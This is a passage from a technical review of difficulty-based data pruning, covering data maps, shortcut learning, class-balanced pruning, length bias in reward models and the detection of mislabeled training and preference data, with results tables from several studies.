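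Selecting examples by difficulty requires an accurate measure of difficulty. In practice, another trained model provides the measure, and its decision boundary differs from the true one. An example close to that model's boundary may be far from the true boundary and therefore less informative. Sorscher and colleagues calculated the effect for perceptrons. If the weights of the model that ranks the examples are 10° away from those of the teacher, which defines the true boundary, keeping less than 24% of a large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20°, the limit rises to 46%.

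"Beyond Neural Scaling Laws" compared ten measures of difficulty on ImageNet, including EL2N and forgetting events, and found more modest results than the theory might suggest. Only a few of the measures allowed a network trained on a clearly smaller subset, about 80% of the images, to match one trained on everything. According to the paper, ImageNet's creators had already removed many uninformative images, which may make further deletion harder.

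*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that selecting examples by a score is generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of a dataset or less, and so can't produce the faster improvement that Sorscher and colleagues hoped for. The 30% threshold is close to the size at which training on ambiguous subsets of WinoGrande stopped working, though this may be a coincidence.

Even among hard examples, the best choice depends on how many are kept. In experiments reported in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), researchers selected images with high difficulty scores. When they deleted 60% of the data, accuracy improved if they also left out the highest-scoring images, which are often mislabeled or unusually difficult. When they deleted only 50%, leaving out those images no longer helped, apparently because the larger training set made the model less sensitive to them.

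### Rare groups can disappear

An average score can hide the loss of a whole category. In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) tested this with several selection methods on image datasets. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, is closely related to variability. It measures how much the probability of the recorded label varies within a window of several epochs, then averages this over the training run. With one network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it gave arguably the best average accuracy of the methods tested but did very badly on the weakest class. When it cut the dataset to 10% of its size, it removed some classes entirely.

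The method tended to delete the most examples from classes that the network already found difficult. It looks for uncertain examples, but if the network barely learns a class, many of that class's examples may be hard-to-learn rather than ambiguous.

Other methods, such as selecting examples by EL2N or forgetting events, led to smaller differences in accuracy between classes, and several methods made these differences slightly smaller than training on the full dataset did. Sorscher and colleagues found that every measure they tried on ImageNet made the classes less balanced, which lowered accuracy. They therefore enforced partial class balance in their experiments there, and a preliminary check found no large differences in how deletion affected individual classes, which suggests that the problem is partly avoidable.

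The method that Vysogorets and colleagues propose sets a quota for each class and then picks examples at random within it. The share of class k to keep is:

dₖ = d × (1 − rₖ) / Z

Here d is the share of the whole dataset to keep, rₖ is the accuracy on class k after a first training run, and Z is the average error rate over the dataset. Suppose two classes are the same size, the model's accuracy is 90% on one and 70% on the other, and we want to keep half of the data. The error rates are 0.1 and 0.3, so Z is 0.2. The formula keeps 25% of the easier class and 75% of the harder one. If the formula gives more than 100% for a class, the program keeps the whole class and spreads the remainder over the other classes.

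Deleting half of CIFAR-100 in this way raised accuracy on the weakest class from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than six points. Combining the quotas with an existing difficulty score often helped too, but selecting examples at random within each class worked best overall. The benefit here therefore came from favoring difficult classes rather than difficult examples within them.

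Vysogorets and colleagues also tested groups that are rare because they contradict a shortcut. In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a model can use the background to guess the type of bird. The quotas substantially improved accuracy on the group where the model did worst. *RCAP* (2026) criticises two newer methods, RS2 and InfoBatch, for also neglecting weak groups. These methods change which examples they leave out during training, so the problem isn't limited to permanent cuts.

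The training subsets in the data-map experiments on SNLI and MultiNLI are unlikely to be missing a whole class, since each dataset has only three labels. They could still be missing a rare combination, such as entailed hypotheses that contain "nobody", and you couldn't tell from the overall accuracy.

### Hard examples can teach a shortcut

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that a few difficult examples can be the main source of a shortcut. The argument so far for keeping difficult examples has assumed instead that shortcuts make examples easy.

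They first trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and ranked the images by their error early in training. They then drew a line through the middle of 100 images from one class, which is 2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network. To test whether this network had learned to use the line, they drew the same line on test images from a different class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

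The network made almost none of these mistakes when the 100 training images were the easiest in their class, but it misclassified nearly all of the test images when the training images were the hardest. With the easy images, the network started to use the line early in training but abandoned it once it had learned to recognise the objects. With the hard images, it couldn't easily recognise the objects, so the line remained useful for reducing its error on them.

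The same pattern appeared in photographs of faces. Mulchandani and Kim trained a network to classify celebrities as male or female using data in which 10% of the men wore glasses and none of the women did. The network often misclassified women with glasses. Deleting the hardest 10% of the photographs of men with glasses greatly reduced these errors, while deleting the easiest 97% had no effect. Deleting a small share of the hardest photographs in each class, without checking who wore glasses, also worked.

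This seems to contradict the results from data maps, but the strength of the shortcut can explain the difference. Mulchandani and Kim found that when a shortcut is strong, nearly all the examples containing it are in the easier half of the dataset. The hardest examples then mostly lack the shortcut, and a model needs those examples to learn the real task. SNLI's telltale words are probably strong enough for this to apply. When a shortcut is weak, as with the glasses, the examples containing it occur at every level of difficulty, and the hardest of them do the most harm.

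For strong shortcuts, Mulchandani and Kim used labels to identify the examples that contain the shortcut, then deleted the hardest of them. The table shows their results for MultiNLI, where the shortcut is that negation words predict contradiction, and for Waterbirds. The worst group is the combination of label and shortcut on which the model is least accurate.

| Dataset and training method | Worst group (%) | Average (%) |
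|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, ordinary training | 65.9 | 82.8 |
| MultiNLI, hardest shortcut examples deleted | 75.9 | 81.1 |
| MultiNLI, group DRO | 77.7 | 81.4 |
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 74.8 | 98.1 |
| Waterbirds, hardest shortcut examples deleted | 90.9 | 92.5 |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 86.0 | 93.2 |

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) keeps all the data but gives more weight to the groups with the highest error. It does slightly better than deletion on MultiNLI and worse on Waterbirds. Both methods require someone to identify the shortcut and label the groups, which AFLite and data maps were meant to avoid.

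These experiments show that keeping difficult examples is not a safe rule if nobody knows how strong the shortcuts are. They don't show which region of a data map to delete. Error early in training doesn't separate ambiguous examples from hard-to-learn ones, so the harmful examples could come from either region.

### Choosing harder examples for newer language models

RoBERTa dates from 2019, and most of the evidence for data maps comes from it or similar models. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, tested a related idea on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service, which doesn't reveal how predictions change during training, so they couldn't draw a data map. Instead they looked for examples on which the fine-tuned model was uncertain, as measured by entropy:

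entropy = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over the probabilities of the three labels. Entropy is highest when the labels are equally likely and close to zero when the model gives one of them nearly all the probability, whether or not that label is correct.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 random SNLI pairs. They then used this model to find the most uncertain pairs in another 10,000, choosing 500 for each of the three labels. They replaced 1,500 random pairs in the original set with these, which kept its size and mix of labels the same, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini again from the start.

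The main outcome was average accuracy on six difficult out-of-distribution tests, including the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. With five seeds, it rose from 59.62% to 61.07%, but the gain was not statistically significant. The gain with twenty seeds was smaller, from 59.57% to 60.51%, but statistically significant. Accuracy on five easier tests barely changed, from 79.80% to 79.91%.

About four fifths of this gain comes from COPA-NLI, a test of choosing the more likely of two causes or effects. Accuracy on it rose from 56.45% to 60.89% over the twenty seeds. The average gain on the other five difficult tests is only about 0.2 points.

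The gain is also small compared with the loss from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini scored 64.75% on the six difficult tests when given three worked examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on 10,000 random pairs raised its SNLI score from 85.02% to 92.47% but lowered its score on the difficult tests by about five points. Choosing harder examples recovered about one of those points.

Stacey and colleagues varied the method in several ways, using five seeds for each.

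| Change to the training set | Difficult tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.62 |
| Replace 15% with random pairs | 59.51 |
| Replace 15% with uncertain pairs | 61.07 |
| Replace 30% with uncertain pairs | 59.41 |
| Replace 45% with uncertain pairs | 60.21 |
| Replace the 15% that are least uncertain with uncertain pairs | 60.68 |
| Replace 15% with uncertain pairs that the model got right | 59.51 |

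Adding more uncertain pairs reduced or removed the benefit. Stacey and colleagues suggest that difficult examples may become over-represented, which would fit the finding that models also need easy ones. In the sixth row, they removed the easiest pairs instead of random ones, and accuracy was no better. At this scale, any benefit therefore came from adding difficult examples, not from deleting easy ones. The difficult pairs helped even though one of the researchers judged 24% of a sample of them to be mislabeled, compared with 4% of the original training pairs. But the differences between these rows are similar in size to the differences between seeds, so the exact order is uncertain.

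As with SNLI, replacing 15% of the MultiNLI training set with uncertain pairs raised the average on the difficult tests, in this case by 1.4 points. On maths problems, replacing 15% of the training set raised average out-of-distribution accuracy only from 19.11% to 19.26%, while replacing half raised it to 19.86%. The larger replacement therefore worked better on maths, the opposite of the pattern in NLI, though both gains are under a point.

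*Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of choosing fine-tuning data for language models, including one that keeps hard-to-learn examples. No method was consistently best. Choosing difficult examples worked well when the researchers kept a large share of the data, as Sorscher and colleagues' theory predicts. When the test data differed substantially from the training data, choosing examples that resembled the test data worked better, but this requires having some of that data in advance.

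They also found that methods designed to select difficult examples can select very different ones. Some chose examples that most researchers would call easy, because the model classified them correctly and they were far from its decision boundary. The property each method measured mattered more than its rule for selecting examples from those measurements.

Their analysis suggests why a measure based on loss, such as low confidence, can be a poor way to choose examples. In a two-class model, the loss's sensitivity to differences between similar examples is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the recorded label. This sensitivity is greatest for examples the model gets completely wrong, which may be mislabeled or unlike anything else in the data. Du, Song and colleagues prefer gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's weights. Under some conditions,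 gradients distinguish best between examples close to the decision boundary. They take more computation, but they are less likely to fill a small training set with examples the model can't learn from.

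## A data map of reward-model training and its length bias

The data maps described so far come from classifiers. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues drew them for reward models in *A Long Way To Go* (2023, revised 2024), a study of why language models write longer responses after training on preferences. Their models started from LLaMA-7B, which is now outdated, but the study is useful here because it compares three ways of changing preference data on the same three datasets.

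| Dataset | Prompts | How one response came to be "chosen" | Pairs | Mean response (tokens) | Chosen response is the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | open-ended questions | people compared the two | 19,600 | 169 | 55.7% |
| Stack | technical questions from Stack Exchange | it had more upvotes | 100,000 | 236 | 59.6% |
| RLCD | conversations | a model wrote the other one after a prompt such as "generate unhelpful outputs" | 40,000 | 45 | 63.1% |

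The last column is also the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer response. On WebGPT that rule does only a little better than chance, but the reward models' scores tracked length far more closely than this would suggest. Singhal and colleagues sampled sets of eight responses to the same prompt and measured the correlation between length and reward within each set. The average was 0.72 for the WebGPT reward model, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

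### How much of the reward comes from length

PPO training with these reward models raised the average response from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bucket:

non-length gain = sum over all buckets b of (n_b / N) × (mean reward in b after PPO − mean reward in b before PPO)

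Here n_b is the number of responses in the bucket, before and after PPO combined, and N is the total. If PPO only moved responses into longer buckets, the result would be zero. On WebGPT it was 0.02 out of a total reward gain of 0.82, or about 2%. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

The WebGPT figure is unreliable because the responses before and after PPO barely overlap in length. A run with a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model gives 15% for WebGPT, 19% for RLCD and 57% for Stack. Stack probably has the highest share partly because its responses were already close to the length limit, which left little to gain by writing more.

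They also ran PPO with no learned reward model at all. The reward depended only on how close a response came to a target length L:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Simulated judges preferred the resulting responses to those of the original model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. In the 2023 version's direct comparisons, the length-only models beat the standard ones 48%, 43% and 48% of the time, so the learned reward did help on Stack. Length-only PPO also changed more than length, since on WebGPT and RLCD it beat sampling eight responses and keeping the longest, even though its responses were shorter.

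Singhal and colleagues first tried to fix the length bias by changing PPO. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average response from 230 tokens to 128, and the resulting model still won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. But responses remained longer than the original model's in every run that worked, and an explicit length penalty made training fail on WebGPT and Stack. This suggested that the bias came mainly from the reward model, and therefore from its training data.

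### From a label's probability to a margin

A preference pair has no label among several whose probability one could track. Singhal and colleagues used the margin instead. They trained each reward model for five epochs and recorded every pair's margin after each one. They dropped the first epoch as too noisy, which leaves four values for pair i:

confidence: m̄ᵢ = (1/4) × Σₑ mᵢ(e), for e = 2 to 5

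variability: sᵢ = √[ (1/4) × Σₑ (mᵢ(e) − m̄ᵢ)² ]

Three made-up pairs show the range of outcomes. The last column converts the mean margin into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Margins in epochs 2 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Probability that the chosen response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.1, −0.1, 0.0, 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| −1.2, −1.6, −1.7, −1.5 | −1.50 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

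The first pair is easy-to-learn. The third is hard-to-learn, since the reward model consistently scores the rejected response higher. The second pair fits none of the usual regions well, because the model gives its two responses about the same score in every epoch.

Margins have no upper or lower limit, so a map of margins isn't bounded by a half circle as a map of probabilities is. Very easy pairs can also still be told apart, as they can with the area under the margin. But the axes have no fixed scale. A reward model that doubled all its scores would rank every pair as before but double every coordinate, so it is safer to compare the shapes of two maps than their numbers.

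### Most pairs sit near zero

On all three datasets, most pairs had a mean margin close to zero that hardly changed between epochs. On SNLI, by contrast, RoBERTa soon fitted most examples with high confidence. The WebGPT pairs were the most concentrated at low variability, and their margins were roughly symmetrical around zero, so the reward model ranked pairs incorrectly about as often, and by about as much, as it ranked them correctly. In the Stack and RLCD maps, the more variable pairs tended to have positive margins, which suggests that the reward models were gradually learning to rank those pairs correctly.

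Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models have trouble learning from most of the data. That is plausible for WebGPT, where the standard reward model ranked only 61.5% of test pairs correctly. But a small margin can also be correct. If 55% of people would prefer one response and 45% the other, the margin that matches their preferences is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. A data map doesn't show whether a margin is small because the reward model failed to learn the preference or because the two responses are about equally good. A reward model with small margins can also have decent accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the margin's sign. The RLCD reward model, for example, ranked 80% of its test pairs correctly.

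When the training pairs were grouped by mean margin, the share of pairs in which the chosen response was longer rose almost in proportion to the margin. The chosen response was nearly always longer in pairs that the reward model ranked correctly by a wide margin, and nearly always shorter in pairs that it ranked incorrectly by a wide margin.

The confidently wrong pairs are better evidence of length bias, because a large positive margin for a longer response could reflect real quality. In the confidently wrong pairs, the model was trained for five epochs to prefer the shorter response and still scored the longer one higher. It may have been responding to something that correlates with length, such as the amount of detail, but the effect on PPO would be much the same.

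"Hard" also has a different meaning here than in the usual argument for filtering, where hard examples lack the shortcut. In this map, the easy pairs follow the rule that longer is better, the hard pairs break it, and the large group in the middle has little to do with that rule.

### Deleting half of the pairs

If a small set of easy pairs causes the reward model to favor longer responses, removing those pairs might reduce the bias. Singhal and colleagues tested this with a method they call confidence-based truncation. They used the mean margins from a first reward model to select about half of the pairs, and trained a new reward model on those.

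It isn't clear which half of the data they kept. The printed rule selects pairs whose mean margin is below a threshold θ₁ and above a threshold θ₂, and the reported results are for θ₁ < θ₂. No pair can meet both conditions. With θ₁ = −0.5 and θ₂ = 0.5, a margin would have to be below −0.5 and above 0.5. The 2023 version describes "keeping a central subset of data" and the 2024 revision describes training on "low-confidence examples". Both descriptions suggest a band around zero, which the rule would select if the thresholds were swapped. If the "and" in the rule should instead be "or", the rule keeps the two ends and deletes the middle. The appendix doesn't resolve this, because it gives no threshold values and shows maps only from reward models trained without the middle or without the top, not from one trained on the middle alone.

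The results fit the central band somewhat better. Each cell below gives the reward model's accuracy on test pairs, then the average correlation between its reward and length. The last two rows show the other changes to the data, which the next part explains.

| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.5% / 0.72 | 70% / 0.55 | 80% / 0.67 |
| Truncated by confidence | 58.8% / 0.67 | 59.5% / 0.31 | 77.2% / 0.57 |
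| Balanced by length | 52.6% / −0.13 | 61.9% / −0.09 | 73.1% / 0.62 |
| With random pairs added | 62.5% / 0.35 | 72.6% / 0.37 | 80% / 0.43 |

Truncation made all three reward models less accurate. The drop of 10.5 points on Stack, which has about 10,000 test pairs, is far too large to be chance. The drop of 2.7 points on WebGPT, which has only about 1,600, is less certain. The correlation with length hardly changed on WebGPT and fell substantially only on Stack, where the reward model also lost half of its advantage over guessing. Training a model only on pairs that the first model couldn't separate might well have this effect, by weakening its preferences of every kind.

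Singhal and colleagues then ran PPO with each of the new reward models. Each cell below gives the mean response length in tokens, followed by the share of comparisons won against standard PPO. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from 50%.

| Reward model trained on | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original model, before PPO) | 100 / 42%* | 203 / 42%* | 59 / 37%* |
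| All pairs | 230 / 50% | 257 / 50% | 94 / 50% |
| Truncated by confidence | 141 / 44%* | 244 / 44%* | 97 / 50% |
| Balanced by length | not run | 148 / 57%* | 82 / 44%* |
| With random pairs added | 139 / 49% | 256 / 58%* | 112 / 44%* |

On WebGPT and Stack, policies trained with the truncated reward models did hardly better against standard PPO than the original model did without PPO. On RLCD, truncation did not change length or quality much.

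Two gaps in the study's design limit what it can show about easy pairs. It has no reward model trained on a random half of the data, so some of the lost accuracy may come from having fewer pairs. And if truncation kept only the central band, it removed the hard pairs along with the easy ones, including most of the pairs that contradict the length rule most strongly. The study gives no accuracy or win rate for a reward model with only the easy pairs removed. The 2023 version reports only that the other kinds of truncation made no notable difference.

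### Balancing lengths and adding random pairs

Length balancing targets the length shortcut directly and needs no data map. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two responses, in steps of 10 tokens, and deleted pairs until the longer response was chosen as often as the shorter one at each size of difference. If the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would delete 100 of the 300. Given how often the longer response is chosen in each dataset, this should remove roughly 11% of the pairs in WebGPT, 19% in Stack and 26% in RLCD, or a little more if the shorter response is chosen more often at some sizes of difference.

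On WebGPT, balancing removed the reward model's length preference but also lowered its accuracy to 52.6%, so close to guessing that Singhal and colleagues didn't run PPO with it. Some of this loss is expected, because the longer response is right more often than not on ordinary WebGPT pairs, and a reward model that ignores length can't use that pattern. But truncation deleted several times as many pairs and reduced accuracy much less. The WebGPT reward model had apparently learned very little without the length cue.

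Stack is the one clear success for balancing. The correlation with length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and accuracy stayed well above chance at 61.9%. After PPO, responses averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the original model and 257 for the standard policy, and the judges preferred them to the standard policy's responses 57% of the time. A reward model can evidently learn something other than length from Stack once length stops predicting the label.

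Balancing can also fail to remove the preference, as it did in RLCD. The correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, although longer and shorter responses now won equally often. Other features may have sustained it. For example, if the helpful responses in RLCD tend to contain more specific suggestions, a reward model that learned to value suggestions would still favor longer responses.

The other fix adds pairs. For each new pair, Singhal and colleagues took a prompt, relabeled its rejected response as chosen, and used the chosen response from a different prompt as the rejected one. The preferred response is therefore the one that addresses the prompt, even if it is mediocre, and style doesn't help identify it. They increased the dataset by 25% this way and found similar patterns with 50%.

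Random pairing was the only change that reduced the correlation with length on all three datasets without lowering accuracy on any. Singhal and colleagues note that it doesn't target length directly. The new pairs may still have slightly favored shorter responses, because the responses relabeled as chosen had been rejected in their original comparisons and so were probably shorter on average than the ones they were now paired against.

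The results after PPO were mixed. On Stack, the win rate rose to 58% with almost no change in length. On WebGPT, responses shrank from 230 tokens to 139 and did about as well as before. On RLCD, they grew from 94 tokens to 112 and did worse, even though the reward model's correlation with length had fallen from 0.67 to 0.43. The correlation measured on sampled responses therefore doesn't reliably predict the results of PPO with that reward model.

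### Maps redrawn after a cut

A data map describes a model in training, so changing the data produces a new map rather than the old one with some points missing. Singhal and colleagues redrew three data maps.

The first map was for WebGPT with the random pairs added. The new pairs formed a separate cluster at high confidence, meaning they were easy for the reward model. The original pairs stayed roughly where they had been, but with more of the upward tilt seen on Stack and RLCD. The reward model learned from the new pairs to check whether a response answers the question, and its dependence on length fell by half, so easy pairs are not harmful in themselves.

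For the second map, Singhal and colleagues deleted the middle of the RLCD data and trained on the two ends. The map kept its shape. They infer that the small amount of remaining data has an "intrinsic tendency" to teach the length correlation, and that the many pairs near zero contribute little to it.

The third map is the closest thing in the study to a test of deleting easy pairs. The study removed the top of the RLCD data, where the reward model had been confidently right, and trained on the rest. The RLCD map lost its tilt, contracted toward zero margin and low variability, and came to resemble the map of WebGPT, the dataset where length dominates most. The reward model separated fewer of the remaining pairs, though it would be expected to separate more if those pairs had held better features that the easy ones were hiding.

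This weakens the case for deleting easy pairs when training reward models. That case assumes the model could learn the real task from the remaining examples and takes the shortcut only because it is available. SNLI roughly fits this assumption, since RoBERTa can learn from nearly all of it. In these preference datasets, the reward model made little progress on most pairs, and the easy ones included much of what it could learn. Sorscher and colleagues' theory also suggests keeping easy examples when a model has learned little.

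The third map is weak evidence because it is a single plot of one dataset. Singhal and colleagues report no correlation with length for the reward model behind it, so its resemblance to the WebGPT map shows that the model was less able to separate pairs, but not that it relied more on length.

### Weak reward models and simulated judges

The win rates come from 12 simulated annotators built on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and an older OpenAI model, which compared responses to 500 prompts per dataset. Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may favor longer responses. That would make the success of balancing on Stack more impressive, since the winning responses were much shorter. It would also explain some of the losses by models with shorter responses, but probably not the loss from truncation on WebGPT. The policy trained with random pairs on that dataset wrote responses of almost the same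 length (139 tokens, compared with 141 for truncation) but won 49% of comparisons, compared with 44% for truncation.

The data maps also come from a longer training run than the working reward models, which trained for one or two epochs, until test accuracy stopped rising. Accuracy hadn't dropped much after five epochs, but the margins of individual pairs may have changed.

Singhal and colleagues also tested a reward model built on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which was only slightly more accurate than the one in their main setup. DPO also lengthened responses on all three datasets, for example from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT. A reward model trained to prefer harmless responses had a correlation with length of about −0.3, perhaps because a refusal is both short and safe. The direction of the length bias therefore depends on which responses are preferred in the training data.

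Recent reward models have much less of this bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, four of them near the state of the art. Across 64 responses per prompt, the correlation between reward and length had a mean absolute value of 0.10. Several of the newer models lean towards shorter answers. When a correct answer to a maths problem was lengthened from about 170 words to about 480, they became less likely to prefer it to a wrong answer. Fein and colleagues link this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long responses. The easy pairs in a data map of such a model's training might be quite different.

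Less reliance on length doesn't guarantee a better reward, either. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning with a recent reward model and a penalty on length. The strongest penalty shortened responses from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues changed the reward, not the data, so their result is only an analogy for filtering. Still, it suggests measuring what else a policy does more of once its reward model stops rewarding length, which Singhal and colleagues' experiments didn't do.

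## Label errors among the hard examples

A filter that deletes easy examples tends to leave the wrong labels behind, where they make up a larger share of the data.

Suppose that 5% of SNLI's 550,000 training labels are wrong, which is 27,500 pairs. If AFLite cuts the dataset to 182,000 pairs and removes none of those, about 15% of the remaining labels are wrong. In the stricter version, with 92,000 pairs, it would be 30%. These are upper bounds, because a real filter removes some errors too. AFLite sets aside a random tenth of the data to train its warm-up model, for example, and about a tenth of the errors go with it, which already lowers the 15% to 13.6%. In general:

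share wrong after = share wrong before × (share of wrong labels that survive / share of all examples that survive)

Filtering cuts SNLI to 182,000 pairs, about a third of its original size, so the share of wrong labels rises only if more than a third of the mislabeled pairs survive. If half of them survived, the share would be 7.6%.

### When a shortcut predicts the wrong label

In one experiment, Le Bras and colleagues flipped some labels in the dataset of concentric rings with the widest gap, choosing only points with planted features that revealed the label. AFLite removed most of the flipped points.

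This is possible because the predictability score measures agreement with the recorded label, even when that label is wrong. If a point's planted features match its flipped label, a linear classifier predicts that label and AFLite deletes the point. If the features match the original class instead, the classifier predicts that class, the score is close to zero, and AFLite keeps the point. The paper doesn't say whether the features were matched to the labels before or after flipping, but the result fits only if it was after.

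AFLite can remove some label errors from SNLI and keep others. Suppose a worker who always uses "nobody" for contradictions writes "Nobody is in the street" about a photo of an empty street. The contradiction label is wrong, but "nobody" predicts it, so AFLite would probably delete the pair. If a worker instead types two hypotheses into the wrong boxes, "The girl is wearing a hat" could be labeled a contradiction of a caption about a girl in a hat. Word overlap suggests entailment, so the classifiers disagree with the label and AFLite keeps the pair. AFLite therefore tends to remove errors that come from the same habit as a shortcut and to keep accidental ones. Le Bras and colleagues don't count either kind in SNLI, so it is unknown how much filtering increases the share of wrong labels.

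### Human accuracy on filtered SNLI

Human accuracy also falls on the filtered data, from 88.1% on SNLI to 82.3% after filtering with ESIM's embeddings, 80.3% with BERT's and 77.8% with RoBERTa's. The RoBERTa figure is for the strict version, and Le Bras and colleagues give no human accuracy for the larger one.

The 10.3-point drop could mean that more of the remaining labels are wrong, since a person who answers correctly gets no credit when the label is wrong. It could also mean that the remaining pairs are harder, so people make more mistakes or give different but defensible answers. Le Bras and colleagues favor the second explanation and note that the drop is much smaller than RoBERTa's 30-point drop.

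The figures come from SNLI's validation pairs, where at least three of five people chose the recorded label, so one person's slip can't determine it. If accuracy means the average share of the five who chose the recorded label, the average number who chose it fell from about 4.4 to 3.9, which looks more like disagreement than carelessness. Phang and colleagues cite earlier research that found genuine disagreement over the harder NLI pairs, and they warn that plain accuracy can mislead on such pairs.

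But many pairs in the training set have only one person's label, so that person's mistakes go uncorrected. The filtered training data may therefore contain more errors than one would expect from the human accuracy figures.

### Finding wrong labels with a data map

Unlike AFLite, a data map can separate many wrong labels from examples that are merely difficult. Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training questions, or about 400. They chose easy-to-learn questions to avoid any that were already mislabeled. After they retrained RoBERTa and redrew the map, the flipped questions had much lower confidence, and some also had higher variability.

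A linear classifier trained to separate flipped questions from untouched ones using only the model's confidence made no errors on a test set built the same way. A classifier that used only variability reached an F1 score of 70%. This test was easier than finding real errors, because all of the flipped questions had been easy ones. Real errors are more likely to occur on confusing questions, where the model would have had low confidence in the right label too.

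On the original data, the confidence classifier flagged 31 of WinoGrande's 40,000 questions, and a similar classifier flagged 15,000 of about 500,000 SNLI pairs. Two of the researchers then relabeled samples of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the recorded labels.

| | Flagged | Wrong or ambiguous among flagged | Wrong or ambiguous among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 31 of 40,000 | 67% | 13% |
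| SNLI | 15,000 of 500,000 | 76% | 4% |

The classifier is clearly better than chance at finding problems, but it misses most of them. In WinoGrande, 67% of the 31 flagged questions is about 21, while 13% of the rest would be more than 5,000. In SNLI, it would find a little over a third of the wrong or ambiguous pairs, which make up about 6% of the dataset. These estimates are rough because the samples were small. The paper reports 50 examples per group, although WinoGrande had only 31 flagged questions. For SNLI, 4% of 50 is two pairs.

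Removing the flagged questions from WinoGrande and retraining made little difference to accuracy, which isn't surprising because fewer than one in a thousand questions were flagged. Removing the 15,000 examples flagged in SNLI would have been a more useful test, but Swayamdipta and colleagues don't report doing this.

All 15,000 flagged SNLI pairs should be in the hard-to-learn third of the dataset, because the classifier flags the pairs with the lowest confidence. That third has about 183,000 pairs, so by the same estimates at least a tenth of it is wrong or ambiguous. Yet in the earlier result, RoBERTa did about as well after training on that third as on the whole dataset. At this level, the errors evidently hurt performance no more than the other hard examples helped it.

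### Ten reward models vote on each pair

Preference data probably has a higher error rate. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of preference pairs. The prompt asks for a single number from 1 to 14 that identifies a topic, with no other text. The chosen response begins with the correct number, 13, but continues with a long series of invented problems and solutions. The method in *RE-PO* estimates the probability that this label is correct at about 0.037.

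Agreement between labelers gives an idea of how common such errors are. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite agreement of about 73% among OpenAI's labelers and 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each person misses it with probability ε, independently of the others. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

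agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Agreement of 73% then corresponds to an error rate of about 16%, and agreement of 63% to about 25%. The true rates are probably lower, because some pairs have no right answer.

To find the errors, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness, with the pairs in a different order for each model. For each pair, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the margin across the ten models, whereas a data map uses the epochs of a single training run. The mean was below zero for about a quarter of the pairs, even though the models had trained on them.

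They also had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, sorted the pairs by mean margin, and compared GPT-4's labels with the recorded ones within each group of 500. The examples in the table come from the training data.

| Group | Example | Mean margin | Standard deviation | GPT-4 agrees with recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | advice on studying for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | 16.4% (lowest 500) |
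| Ambiguous | two replies that both ask what kind of running plan the user wants | 0.003 | 0.22 | 54.4% (500 near zero) |
| Strong | refusing to give a singer's home address, or giving one | 9.16 | 0.99 | 95.6% (highest 500) |

GPT-4 agreed with the recorded labels on 16.4% of pairs in the lowest group, far below chance. On most of those pairs, it agreed with the reward models instead. For pairs near zero, it agreed with the labels about half the time.

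The standard deviation was lowest in the middle and rose toward both ends. Larger margins leave more room for models to differ, so a high value at the ends doesn't necessarily mean that they disagree about which response is better. Another experiment suggests that the spread is still useful. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trained five preference models on separate parts of UltraFeedback, with labels from a synthetic judge. Their average prediction matched the judge's preference 92.0% of the time where their predictions varied least. In the tenth of the data where they varied most, it matched only 59.4% of the time, so the average is a poor reason to overrule a label there.

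### Training on each group, flipping and softening

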